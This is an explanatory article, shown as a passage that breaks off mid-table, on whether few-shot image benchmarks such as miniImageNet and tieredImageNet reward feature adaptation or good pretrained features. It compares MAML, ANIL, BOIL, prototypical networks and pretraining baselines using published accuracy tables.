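# Task diversity in few-shot learning benchmarks: whether miniImageNet, tieredImageNet and similar tests reward adaptation or good pretrained features

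## What do miniImageNet and similar benchmarks ask a model to do?

Few-shot learning means learning to recognise something new from a handful of labelled examples. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gave the example of a child who can recognise giraffes after seeing one picture, while the deep networks of the time needed hundreds or thousands. Since then, researchers have compared few-shot methods on a small family of image benchmarks that share one format. A model first trains on many small classification problems. It is then tested on new problems about kinds of object absent from its training, with only one or a few labelled pictures of each kind.

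The format suits meta-learning, in which a model should get better at learning as it meets more problems. But *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that a much simpler method matched or beat the elaborate methods of the time. The simpler method is to train a network in the ordinary way on all the training classes at once, freeze it, and fit a simple classifier on top for each new problem. One proposed explanation is that the training problems differ so little from one another (low task diversity) that a model never has to learn how to change its features.

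### One task from start to finish

These benchmarks are made up of tasks, also called episodes. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. Random guessing has an average accuracy of 1/N.

In a 5-way 1-shot task, a model must sort photographs into five classes after seeing one labelled example of each. miniImageNet contains photographs in 100 classes and reserves 20 of the classes for testing. For each test task, a program draws five of the 20 at random, for example electric guitar, lion, vase, school bus and ant, and numbers them 1 to 5 in the order drawn. Lion is class 2 in this task but might be class 5 in the next. The program then picks one photograph of each class, and these five labelled images form the support set, the only material from which the model can learn the task. The program also picks further photographs of the same classes, say 15 of each, to form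 a query set of 75 images. The model has to give each of these a number from 1 to 5. If it gets 40 right, it scores 53.3%, against 20% for guessing. The model then discards whatever it learned from the support set, and the program draws another five classes.

Accuracy on a single task is a poor measure of a model, so papers average over many tasks. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used 600 test tasks, and *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues, 2018) used 10,000. The 2017 paper reported 49.42% accuracy for its method on this kind of task, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.78 percentage points. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 10 points across tasks, presumably because some sets of five classes are much easier to tell apart than others.

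All of this is meta-testing, when researchers score the model. Meta-training comes first and usually uses tasks of the same form, drawn from 64 other classes. The model again learns from a support set and predicts the labels of a query set, but now the training algorithm uses its errors on the query set to update its parameters, and the update carries over to the next task. Researchers use tasks from the remaining 16 classes for validation, to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep.

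Vinyals and colleagues justified the resemblance between the phases with the rule that "test and train conditions must match". Researchers don't always follow it strictly. Snell and colleagues got better results on 5-way 1-shot tests by meta-training on 30-way tasks, and conjectured that harder tasks push the network to make finer distinctions.

### Five benchmarks

Omniglot, the oldest of the common benchmarks, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk drew each character, for a total of 32,460 images according to *Memory Matching Networks for One-Shot Image Recognition* (2018). The usual split uses 1,200 characters for training and 423 for testing. Researchers also rotate every character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and count each rotation as a separate class, which gives 4,800 training classes. Omniglot had little room for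 improvement left by 2016, when Vinyals and colleagues reached 98.1% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks.

The same team built miniImageNet as a harder test that would still fit in a computer's memory. They chose 100 classes at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took 600 images of each, and shrank them to 84 by 84 pixels. Their split had 80 training and 20 test classes. The split that nearly everyone now uses, with 64 training, 16 validation and 20 test classes, comes from Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle. Snell and colleagues point out that it uses a different set of 100 classes. Scores on the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable.

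When classes are split at random, a model can be tested on a class closely related to one it trained on. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the Ravi and Larochelle split, where "pipe organ" is a training class and "electric guitar" is a test class. In real use, there is no guarantee that a new class will have such a close relative in the training data. Ren and colleagues therefore built tieredImageNet, which groups 608 ImageNet classes into 34 broader categories and assigns each category to a single split: 20 categories (351 classes) for training, 6 (97 classes) for validation and 8 (160 classes) for testing. They excluded any class that belonged to more than one category. All the musical instruments are in the training set.

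The test categories are separate from the training categories, but some are more closely related to them than others. "Working dog" is a test category while hounds and terriers are in training, and Ren and colleagues call the two groups fairly similar. "Geological formation", another test category, has no such close relative in training. Ren and colleagues chose the test categories to cover a range of distances from the training categories.

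The other two benchmarks reuse CIFAR-100, a standard set of 100 classes with 600 tiny photographs each, 32 by 32 pixels. Bertinetto and colleagues made CIFAR-FS because Omniglot had become too easy and a model could take hours to train on miniImageNet. They sampled it at random, by the same criteria as miniImageNet. Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste (2018), in *TADAM*, made FC100 from the same photographs and split it by superclass, to reduce the information that training and test classes share. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes. Twelve go to training, which leaves four each for validation and testing. (Oreshkin and colleagues print five each, which cannot be right, since it would make 22.)

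| Benchmark | Images | Training / validation / test classes | Basis of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Handwritten characters, 20 per class | 1,200 / none in the usual split / 423, before rotation | Mostly by alphabet |
| miniImageNet | Photographs, 600 per class | 64 / 16 / 20 | Random |
| tieredImageNet | Photographs, about 1,280 per class on average | 351 / 97 / 160 | By category |
| CIFAR-FS | Tiny photographs, 600 per class | 64 / 16 / 20 | Random |
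| FC100 | Tiny photographs, 600 per class | 60 / 20 / 20 | By superclass |

All of these benchmarks test on classes that are absent from training, but they differ in how similar the test classes are to the training classes. Splitting by category makes the test classes less similar to the training classes, but it does not make the training tasks more varied. A tieredImageNet training task still consists of five object classes drawn at random from one pool.

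### 915 million tasks from 64 classes

The number of possible training tasks sounds enormous. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, define a task by its ordered list of classes, since the order fixes which class gets which number. For 5-way tasks on miniImageNet the count is

64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60 = 914,941,440,

or about 915 million. Most of these are the same problem with the labels shuffled. Any five classes can take the numbers 1 to 5 in 120 orders, and dividing by 120 leaves 7,624,512 distinct sets of classes. Each set yields many different episodes, too, because the program picks fresh photographs every time.

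All 7.6 million sets come from the same 64 classes, though. Each class, such as pipe organ, appears in 595,665 of them, or about one in thirteen. Two tasks drawn at random have about a 34% chance of sharing at least one class. Even when they share none, both require the model to identify which of five kinds of object a photograph shows.

Tian and colleagues pointed out that the classes in these benchmarks are mutually exclusive, even between tasks, so no photograph is a pipe organ in one task and something else in another. One can therefore merge all the training tasks into a single 64-way classification problem. A network that solved that problem perfectly could solve every training task once it knew which five classes the task included and how the program had numbered them. The 915 million figure therefore reflects how many combinations one can draw from a pool and is a poor measure of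 task diversity.

### Three ways to solve a task

Most methods for these benchmarks use a convolutional neural network, a kind of network suited to images, which can be divided into a body and a head. The body is all the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features. The head is the final layer, which turns those features into a score for each class. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) explains why the two need separate treatment. In one task the five outputs might stand for dog, cat, frog, cupcake and phone, in that order, and in the next for airplane, frog, boat, car and pumpkin. "Frog" has moved from the third output to the second. No single head could be right for both tasks, so the head has to change with each task. Whether the body also has to change is an open question, and the three approaches below treat it differently.

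Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, or MAML, is the approach that allows everything to change. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, set out to find a starting point from which a few steps of ordinary training would solve a new task. Write θ for all the parameters of the network, body and head together, and L(θ; S) for its classification loss on a set of images S. For task i, with support set Sᵢ and query set Qᵢ, the inner loop takes one or more gradient steps on the support set:

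θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Sᵢ)

Here α is a step size and θ′ᵢ is the network as adapted to task i. The outer loop then improves the starting point θ, and it does so according to how well the adapted networks do on their query sets:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ)

The sum runs over a batch of tasks, β is a second step size, and the gradient is with respect to the original θ. Since θ′ᵢ itself depends on θ through a gradient, the outer update needs a gradient of a gradient. By the chain rule, each task contributes

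(I − α ∇²L(θ; Sᵢ)) ∇L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. Finn and colleagues also tried a cheaper first-order version that ignores the second derivatives. The outer loop never asks whether θ classifies anything well as it stands, only whether it does so after the inner loop has run. At meta-testing only the inner loop remains: the network starts at θ, takes a few steps on the five support images, and labels the query images.

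These formulas apply to the body and the head in the same way, so MAML can rebuild its features for every task. But Finn and colleagues noted that if the features suit many tasks, small changes, mainly to the top layer, may be enough.

Prototypical networks, the method of Snell and colleagues, do without an inner loop. The body f turns each support image into a point in feature space. The prototype of class k, written cₖ, is the average of that class's support points, and in a 1-shot task it is simply the one point available. The network then compares a query image x with each prototype:

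p(class k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

where d is the squared Euclidean distance and the sum runs over the classes of the task. If a query point lies at squared distances 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 from the five prototypes, the network gives the nearest class a probability of 67% and the runner-up 25%. Meta-training adjusts the body so that the right prototype tends to be the nearest. During a task the body stays exactly as it is.

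Snell and colleagues showed that a prototypical network in effect has a linear head. Expanding the negative squared distance and dropping the term that is the same for every class leaves a linear function of the features, with weights 2cₖ and bias −cₖ·cₖ. Since cₖ is the average of the features of class k's labelled examples, the network gets a new head for each task by taking averages.

The pretraining baseline is the plain recipe from the start of this section. Tian and colleagues pool all the meta-training images and train a network to tell all the training classes apart, 64 of them on miniImageNet, with the usual cross-entropy loss. There are no episodes. Then they throw away the 64-way head and freeze the body. For each test task they pass the support images through the body and fit a logistic regression to the resulting features: they choose a weight matrix W and a bias vector b to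 minimise

Σₜ ℓ(W f(xₜ) + b, yₜ) + R(W, b)

over the support images xₜ and their labels yₜ. Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and R is a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters. Their main network produces 640 features per image, so a 5-way head has 3,200 weights, and in a 1-shot task it has five points to fit them to.

Prototypical networks and the pretraining baseline thus do nearly the same thing at test time, since both keep the body fixed and put a new linear head on it. Prototypical networks train the body on episodes, while the baseline trains it on one big classification problem. MAML is the only one of the three that could change its features for a new task.

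### Two meanings of "inducing representation learning"

In this literature, a representation is the set of features that a network's body computes. The claim that a benchmark does or does not "induce representation learning" is ambiguous, and people who argue over it may mean different things.

Saying that miniImageNet induces representation learning may mean that training on it leads a model to learn good features. In that sense it plainly does, because a model needs learned features to do well on its tasks. Ren and colleagues tried 5-way 1-shot tasks without them. Matching each query image to the nearest support image by raw pixels scored 26.7%, and matching on the output of an untrained convolutional network scored 24.0%, both barely above the 20% expected by chance. A prototypical network scored 43.6%, even though it used only 40% of the labels.

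The phrase may also mean that the tasks require feature adaptation, in which a model uses the support set to change its features for each task. The alternative is feature reuse, in which the body stays fixed and the model fits a new head or just compares features. If one good set of features serves every task in a benchmark, the benchmark can require excellent features without requiring feature adaptation.

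*Toward Better Generalization in Few-Shot Learning through the Meta-Component Combination* (Zeng, 2025) gives an example of a task that demands adaptation. Suppose a model has learned to sort fruit by type, so its features place red apples near green apples and far from red strawberries. If the classes in a new task are colours, those features are close to the worst possible, because they group fruit of different colours and separate fruit of the same colour.

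A single body could handle both tasks in this example if its features encoded both type and colour. A new head could then weight one or the other, provided the support set had enough examples to show which mattered, so the example doesn't show that the features must adapt. Zeng's remedy works in roughly this way. It keeps the body fixed during a task and adjusts how the classifier combines a set of learned components. Tasks would force feature adaptation only if they differed by more than any one body can encode at once, or by more than a new head can pick out from a few examples.

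miniImageNet and its relatives do not even go as far as the fruit example. A photograph in them has one label for good, and no task ever asks for the red things.

Hardly anyone doubts that these benchmarks reward good features. The dispute is mainly over whether they also reward adapting those features to each task, and whether more varied training tasks would change that. Raghu and colleagues found that in networks trained with MAML on miniImageNet, the body barely changes during the inner loop. This could be because no task there requires a change, or because MAML is poor at making such changes. A benchmark that never requires them can't show which explanation is right.

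## Do meta-learned models change their features for a new task?

Raghu and colleagues found in a set of experiments that MAML leaves the network's body (the layers before the final classifier) almost unchanged when it adapts to a new miniImageNet task. Later work has made the body change during adaptation, which has sometimes improved accuracy. It is therefore still debatable how much of the original result is due to MAML itself, the small network or the benchmark.

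### Freezing the body at test time

Raghu and colleagues used ordinary MAML to train a small network with four convolutional layers and a head. During training, the inner loop could adjust every layer. At test time, they froze the first layer, then the first two, and so on until all four convolutional layers were frozen. Accuracy did not collapse, which suggests that the model was not solving new tasks by rebuilding its features.

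It didn't. With the whole body frozen, accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks went from 46.9% to 46.3%, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs. On 5-shot tasks it went from 63.1% to 61.0%. That loss is still small, but it exceeds the variation between runs (about half a point), and most of it appeared when the third layer joined the frozen ones. So with five labelled photographs per class, the inner loop seems to have done a little useful work in the upper layers. (The paper gives an unusual split of 64, 12 and 24 classes and describes its test tasks as coming from "validation classes", so its scores are safer to compare with one another than with those of other papers.)

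The team also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how much the features changed. They passed the same images through a layer before and after the inner loop and recorded the output of every channel. CCA finds the weighted mix of "before" channels and the weighted mix of "after" channels that correlate most strongly across the images, then the next such pair, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, where 1 means the two sets of features carry the same information and 0 means they are unrelated.

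Every layer of the body scored above 0.9, while the head scored below 0.5. By comparison, the bodies of two networks trained by MAML from different random starting points scored only 0.51 against each other. The pattern was present after 10,000 of the 30,000 training iterations.

CCA ignores any change that a linear recombination of the channels could undo, so it would miss an inner loop that only amplified the most useful features. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is sensitive to some of those changes, gave the same result. But Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) avoided CKA in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* because earlier work had found that it can miss the removal of up to 97% of a layer's principal components, its main directions of variation. The freezing experiment is better evidence than either measure because it directly tests whether the changes matter for accuracy.

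### Taking the inner loop apart: ANIL and NIL

If the body hardly changes, MAML could perhaps do without changing it. Write φ for the parameters of the body, w for those of the head, and L for the loss on the support set. One inner step is then

φ′ = φ − α₁ ∂L/∂φ

w′ = w − α₂ ∂L/∂w

MAML's inner loop uses the same step size for the network's body and head. Raghu and colleagues set the body's step size to zero in both training and testing, and named the result ANIL, for Almost No Inner Loop. For each training task, the body turns the support images into features, a few gradient steps adjust only the head, and the adjusted head classifies the query images. The outer loop still updates both parts, so the body changes only between tasks.

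ANIL scored 46.7% on 1-shot and 61.5% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, against 46.9% and 63.1% for MAML. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, ANIL scored 96.2% and MAML 93.7%. ANIL was also about 1.7 times faster per training step and 4.1 times faster at test time. MAML's small lead on 5-shot miniImageNet may not mean much, because Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, reran both methods with other settings and found ANIL ahead, 63.0% to 61.8%.

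NIL (No Inner Loop) goes further and discards the head after training, so no part of the network changes for a test task. It classifies a query image by a vote over the support labels, with each support image's vote weighted by the cosine similarity between its features and the query's, both computed by the body. Tested this way, a network trained with ANIL scored 48.0% on 1-shot and 62.2% on 5-shot tasks, slightly more than ANIL with its head.

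It may seem odd that a network trained with a head does so well without one. Kao, Chiu and Chen (2021), in *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification*, offer an explanation. Suppose the head starts at zero and the body f stays fixed during the inner loop. In a 5-way 1-shot task, one gradient step with step size α gives class k the weights

wₖ = (α/5)(f(xₖ) − f̄)

where xₖ is the support image of class k and f̄ is the average of the five support features. The score of a query image x for class k is the inner product of wₖ and f(x). The part with f̄ is the same for every class, so the network picks the class whose support image has the largest inner product with the query. The inner loop has, in effect, copied the support features into the head, and the head compares the query with them. NIL makes much the same comparison directly. The outer loop, for its part, trains the body to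 give images of one class similar features and images of different classes dissimilar ones, which is known as supervised contrastive learning.

The derivation assumes a fixed body, which Kao and colleagues justify partly by the freezing result, so it can't count as independent evidence for feature reuse. It does help explain why the head can reduce accuracy. In ordinary MAML, the head starts each test task with weights left over from earlier training tasks. Kao and colleagues raised test accuracy just by resetting those weights to zero before each test task.

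The head's starting point still matters if one keeps the inner loop. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, replaced MAML's learned head with a random one at test time. Accuracy fell, and extra gradient steps did not close the gap. The NIL result therefore means that good features let one drop the learned head and compare features instead, but not that any head will work.

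Raghu and colleagues suspected that feature reuse extends well beyond MAML. Some methods encode the whole support set jointly, so the features of one image depend on the other images in the task. This should help a lot if adapting to the task is important. Vinyals and colleagues' matching networks scored 44.2% on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks with joint encoding and 41.2% without it. Joint encoding helped somewhat, but the method reached most of its accuracy without any adaptation.

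### Better features, or features that suit a simple comparison

The same paper compared ways of training the body. Each row of the table shows miniImageNet scores for the same small network trained in a different way. The first two columns of scores use NIL, and the last uses a head that adapts by gradient steps.

| Training of the body | NIL, 1-shot | NIL, 5-shot | Adapted head, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
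| MAML | 48.4% | 61.5% | 46.9% |
| ANIL | 48.0% | 62.2% | 46.7% |
| Ordinary training on all classes at once | 39.7% | 54.4% | 38.4% |
| NIL in training too | 38.3% | 43.0% | – |
| None (random features) | 32.9% | 43.2% | 32.1% |
| All tasks at once, one shared head | 26.5% | 34.2% | 26.5% |

The last row did worse than no training at all, probably because the changing class numbers give a shared head contradictory training signals.

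Raghu and colleagues concluded from the fourth row that a head is important during training. That seems too strong, because prototypical networks also train without a learned head and reached 49.42%. They use squared distance instead of cosine similarity and differ in other settings, so the 38.3% may be due more to this particular version than to training without a head.

The third row matters more for the wider dispute, because ordinary training trailed MAML by almost nine points there, while Tian and colleagues found that it matched or beat the best meta-learning methods. The explanation has to be more specific than whether a classifier is fitted for each task. Tian and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each task and NIL fits no classifier, but the last column shows that a head adapted by gradient steps did not help either.

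Accuracy also depends partly on how well the head suits the features. In *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020) took bodies that had gone through ordinary training and tried several heads on the same features. On 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, a four-layer body scored 28.8% when the head compared queries with class averages, 44.3% with MAML's gradient steps, and 48.4% with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places the boundary between classes as far as possible from the examples. With ResNet-12, a larger 12-layer network, the same three heads scored 41.9%, 46.4% and 56.2%. Ordinary training may well produce good features that a crude comparison or a few gradient steps can't use well.

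Huisman and colleagues tested this more directly by freezing each network's body and fitting a new output layer to tell all the test classes apart. They fitted this layer on 60% of the test images, far more than any few-shot task provides. Features from ordinary training gave the highest accuracy in every case they tried, including with the four-layer network.

The other part is the size of the network. Huisman and colleagues suggest that a small network can't store features for all the training classes at once, so it helps to train for performance after adaptation. A larger network can store them. The two results are therefore compatible. MAML produced better features for a small network with a simple head, and ordinary training later did better with larger networks and a head fitted properly to each task.

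### What meta-training does to the features

Goldblum and colleagues also compared the features themselves, dividing the variance within each class by the variance between classes. A low ratio means tight, well-separated clusters. Such clusters matter most in 1-shot tasks, where a single photograph represents each class. If the clusters are loose, an unlucky choice of photograph puts the boundary in the wrong place, even when a straight line could separate the classes perfectly.

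They proved that, for two classes, if the ratio of variances is below ε, a linear classifier built from one example per class is right with probability at least 1 − 32ε/(1 − ε). The bound is positive only when ε is below 1/33, so it helps explain why tight clusters help but doesn't predict the accuracy of real networks.

The measurements used MetaOptNet and R2-D2 (Bertinetto et al.), which both keep the body fixed in the inner loop and solve for the best head. MetaOptNet does this with a support vector machine and R2-D2 with ridge regression. On miniImageNet, meta-training with MetaOptNet gave a ratio of 1.29, compared with 3.13 for ordinary training of the same network. For R2-D2, the ratios were 2.60 and 3.58.

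Goldblum and colleagues then added a penalty for loose clusters to ordinary training. With the ResNet-12, 1-shot accuracy rose from 56.2% to 59.4%, about halfway to MetaOptNet's 62.6%, and training took 7.4 hours instead of 88. On CIFAR-FS, the penalty closed the gap (72.3% against 72.0%). Much of what these methods add on 1-shot tasks is therefore a property of the features that can be learned without training on few-shot tasks.

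Meta-learning's advantage also shrinks with more examples per class. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, MetaOptNet scored 78.6% and ordinary training scored 76.7%, while R2-D2 matched ordinary training. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks, ordinary training outperformed both meta-learning methods.

MAML was an exception. Its ratio was 3.94 after 1-shot training and 3.70 after 5-shot training, both worse than the 3.35 of an ordinary network of the same design. This seems to conflict with the NIL scores, where MAML's features did much better than ordinary ones. However, Goldblum and colleagues used distances to measure clusters on the training classes, while NIL used angles between features to measure accuracy on new classes. Kao and colleagues also found that leftover weights in MAML's head interfere with its contrastive training, which could loosen the clusters. None of these papers resolves the conflict.

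### Forcing the body to move

BOIL (Body Only update in Inner Loop), a method by Oh and colleagues, does the reverse of ANIL. It sets α₂ to zero, so the head stays fixed during a task and only the body adapts. When the numbering of the classes changes, the body has to move each class's features towards those the head already classifies as that number.

The table gives 5-shot accuracy for a four-layer network. Cars contains photographs of car models, and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species.

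| Training data → test data | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet → miniImageNet | 61.8% | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| tieredImageNet → tieredImageNet | 64.7% | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Cars → Cars | 53.2% | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| CUB → CUB | 69.7% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| miniImageNet → Cars | 44.6% | 46.6% | 50.6% |
| Cars → CUB | 32.2% | 38.0% | 45.9% |

BOIL also led on most 1-shot tests, but by smaller margins, and ANIL beat it on tieredImageNet (49.4% to 48.6%). Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings favor BOIL, but say it still wins when each method uses its own best settings.

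Adaptation changed the last convolutional layer of BOIL's body substantially and the first three only a little, as measured by CKA. Before adaptation, BOIL's features were of little use for classification. Comparing queries with class averages, without the head, gave 32.0% accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks before adaptation and 64.6% after.

Oh and colleagues take all this as evidence that few-shot learning needs feature adaptation, but their own test without a head makes that hard to accept for miniImageNet. In that test, ANIL's features scored 66.1% without any adaptation, which is higher than the score for BOIL's adapted features and about the same as the 66.5% that BOIL reached with its head. ANIL's features were just as good as BOIL's, so nearly all of BOIL's lead over ANIL on that benchmark came from ANIL's poorly adapted head.

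Some of the change in BOIL's features only matches classes to their numbers for the task, which the head does in MAML and ANIL. BOIL would have to change its features even if they already separated the classes perfectly. Oh and colleagues reply that the last convolutional layer is not just another head, because it starts from poorly separated features and transforms them non-linearly. That describes BOIL fairly, but it doesn't show that a task needed the transformation.

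The case for adaptation is only a little stronger when the kind of image changes. With training on miniImageNet and testing on Cars, ANIL without a head scored 49.6%, one point behind BOIL. Oh and colleagues don't report this comparison for the tests where BOIL's lead was largest, such as Cars → Cars and Cars → CUB, so adaptation may have contributed more there.

### Algorithm, network or benchmark

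BOIL shows that a small network can change its features substantially on miniImageNet, so neither the network nor the benchmark prevents such change. MAML's body barely changes because MAML's training finds a solution that doesn't require it to change.

MAML can also find a starting point that works only after adaptation. Huisman and colleagues tested it on a toy problem with a single parameter and two tasks, whose best values were 5 and 100. One task's loss had a long, gentle slope, so its gradient was small far from the best value. Ordinary training settled on the best value for the first task and never learned the second. MAML, when allowed 25 inner steps, found a starting point of about 85, which was wrong for both tasks but close enough to adapt to either.

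The number of inner steps also matters on the real benchmarks. In *How to Train Your MAML to Excel in Few-Shot Classification*, Ye and Chao (2021) varied the inner loop from 1 to 20 steps, using a ResNet-12 whose body had already gone through ordinary training. Most earlier work had used five or fewer steps. On 1-shot tieredImageNet tasks, accuracy rose from 59.1% with 5 steps to 65.7% with 15. On miniImageNet it rose from 62.9% to 64.4%.

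They then gave every output of the head the same starting weights, so that MAML no longer depended on how the classes were numbered. When they repeated the freezing experiment, the model needed to adapt its body to reach its best accuracy in three of four cases (1-shot and 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet). With adaptation it scored 84.3% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, while prototypical networks, whose bodies stay fixed, scored 80.5%.

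This is the clearest revision of the original finding, since it uses the same kind of benchmark, but it shares a weakness with the original experiment. Freezing the body at test time, after training in which it could adapt, shows only how much that particular model relies on adaptation. A model trained from the start without adapting its body to each task might have done as well, which is why Raghu and colleagues needed ANIL as well as freezing.

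A larger network alone does not seem to explain Ye and Chao's result. Oh and colleagues also tried a ResNet-12, with a single inner step, and MAML and ANIL tied at 68.5% on 5-shot miniImageNet. The longer inner loop, the pretrained body or the change to the head is a likelier cause. The network's design may still matter, since *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) reports that a modified design, the HyperResNet, suits rapid adaptation under MAML better than a standard ResNet.

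Other recent work mostly repeats the feature-reuse finding or narrows it to the early layers. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes MAML as learning good features, with early layers that barely change. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds, paired bodies from one method with heads from another and found that MAML's features worked competitively with ANIL's head without further adaptation. In *Meta-Learning for Physically-Constrained Neural System Identification* (2025), which fits models of physical systems to measurements, the best results came from fixing the first layers of the encoder and adapting the later ones. BOIL's changes were also mostly in the last layer of the body.

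Theory doesn't settle which explanation is correct either. *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* (2022) proves that both methods recover the right features in a simplified linear setting, given sufficiently diverse tasks and a suitable starting point. But the setting assumes that all tasks share the same underlying features, so task diversity helps the body learn those features without requiring it to change them between tasks.

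To isolate the benchmark's role, Miranda and colleagues kept MAML as it was and changed only the tasks. On synthetic regression problems designed to need different features, MAML's body changed considerably more than it had on miniImageNet.

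## Can ordinary pretraining match meta-learning on these benchmarks?

Ordinary pretraining largely matches meta-learning on these benchmarks. With the same 12-layer network, it roughly tied with the best meta-learning method of 2020 on miniImageNet and beat it on tieredImageNet. Methods that pretrain first and then meta-train have since taken a small lead. Networks pretrained on outside data, such as the whole of ImageNet, score far higher than any of these, but the training data for most of them included the test classes.

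### A better-trained baseline

In early papers, ordinary pretraining looked weak. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen et al., 2019) retested it alongside MAML, matching networks, prototypical networks and relation networks (which learn the function that compares two images). Every method used the same optimizer and the same data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes).

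Chen and colleagues raised the ordinary pretraining baseline's score on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks from the previously published 51.0% to 62.5%, mostly by adding data augmentation to pretraining. This was about the same as MAML's 62.7% with the same four-layer network, but the baseline still trailed MAML on 1-shot tasks, 42.1% to 46.5%.

Another version of the baseline used a head that scores each class by the angle between an image's features and a weight vector for the class. Pretraining with this head pulls the features of each class closer together. This version reached 48.2% accuracy on 1-shot tasks and 66.4% on 5-shot tasks, close to the 49.3% and 66.6% of relation networks, the best of the meta-learning methods.

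Chen and colleagues then tested deeper networks. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the six methods (two baselines and four meta-learners) for the shallowest and deepest networks.

| Tasks | Four-layer network | ResNet-34 (34 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds), 1-shot | 47.1–62.3% | 67.3–73.5% |
| CUB (birds), 5-shot | 64.2–79.3% | 83.2–87.9% |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 42.1–49.3% | 49.8–53.9% |
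| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 62.5–66.6% | 65.9–76.2% |

People often cite this paper for the finding that deeper networks shrink the gaps between methods. They did on birds, where the gaps fell by more than half, and to some extent on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks the gap more than doubled, because the plain baseline gained 11 points from the deeper network and MAML gained only 3. (The deeper network also took larger images, so depth may not deserve all the credit.)

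The same paper introduced a harder test, in which models trained on miniImageNet had to tell apart bird species from the CUB dataset. Only 3 of the 64 training classes are birds, and none of them is among the species in CUB, as *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) points out. On 5-shot tasks with an 18-layer network, the plain baseline scored 65.6%, prototypical networks 62.0% and MAML 51.3%.

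Chen and colleagues blamed a lack of adaptation. MAML improved considerably with 100 gradient steps on the support set, and so did matching networks with a new linear head for each task. Ye and Chao later also found that MAML had been taking too few inner steps. These results are weak evidence for feature adaptation, though, because the winning baseline kept its feature extractor fixed.

Handwriting was an exception. On 1-shot Omniglot tasks the baseline scored 94.9% and MAML 98.6%. When models trained on Omniglot had to classify digits and Latin letters from another dataset, the baseline scored 63.9% and relation networks 75.6%. Chen and colleagues suspected overfitting, because they had used no augmentation for these tests. With five examples per class, the gaps shrank to less than a point on Omniglot and about three points on the other dataset.

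### Fine-tuning the whole network

A baseline that does well with a fixed body might do better if the body also adapts to each task. Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (*A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, 2019) pretrained a large network (WRN-28-10) in the ordinary way. For each task, they added a head and set each class's weights to the average output for that class's support images, scaled to unit length. They then fine-tuned every layer for 25 passes over the support set.

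| | miniImageNet 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-shot | tieredImageNet 1-shot | tieredImageNet 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head from averages, no fine-tuning | 56.2% | 73.3% | 67.5% | 82.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the support set | 57.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning with unlabelled query images too | 65.7% | 78.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% |

Fine-tuning made little difference with one example per class, and it slightly reduced accuracy on tieredImageNet. With five examples per class, it raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. That gain may not have come from better features, because fine-tuning changed the head as well as the body, and the head started as a crude set of averages.

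The method in the last row of the table receives all 75 query images together, without labels, and adjusts the network until its predictions for them are confident. This is called transductive learning, and it is unfair to compare its scores with those of methods that classify each query image separately. It is also slow, taking about 21 seconds for a 1-shot task, compared with 0.07 seconds for a prototypical network with the same body.

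An average over 1,000 tasks can be precise even when a method's accuracy varies widely from task to task. Dhillon and colleagues therefore went too far when they warned that, because of this variation, progress on these benchmarks "may be illusory". But a gain of one or two points is small compared with how much accuracy depends on which five classes a task happens to include.

### One 64-way problem and a logistic regression

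Tian and colleagues made the strongest case for ordinary pretraining. They merged the training tasks into one problem, trained a network on it, and then fit a logistic regression for each test task. Their network was the same ResNet-12 that MetaOptNet used. The table compares their main results with the published scores of other methods.

| Method | Network | miniImageNet 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-shot | tieredImageNet 1-shot | tieredImageNet 5-shot |
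|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Four layers, 32 filters each | 48.70% | 63.11% | 51.67% | 70.30% |
| Prototypical networks | Four layers, 64 filters each | 49.42% | 68.20% | 53.31% | 72.69% |
| Pretraining baseline | Four layers, 64 filters each | 55.25% | 71.56% | 56.18% | 72.99% |
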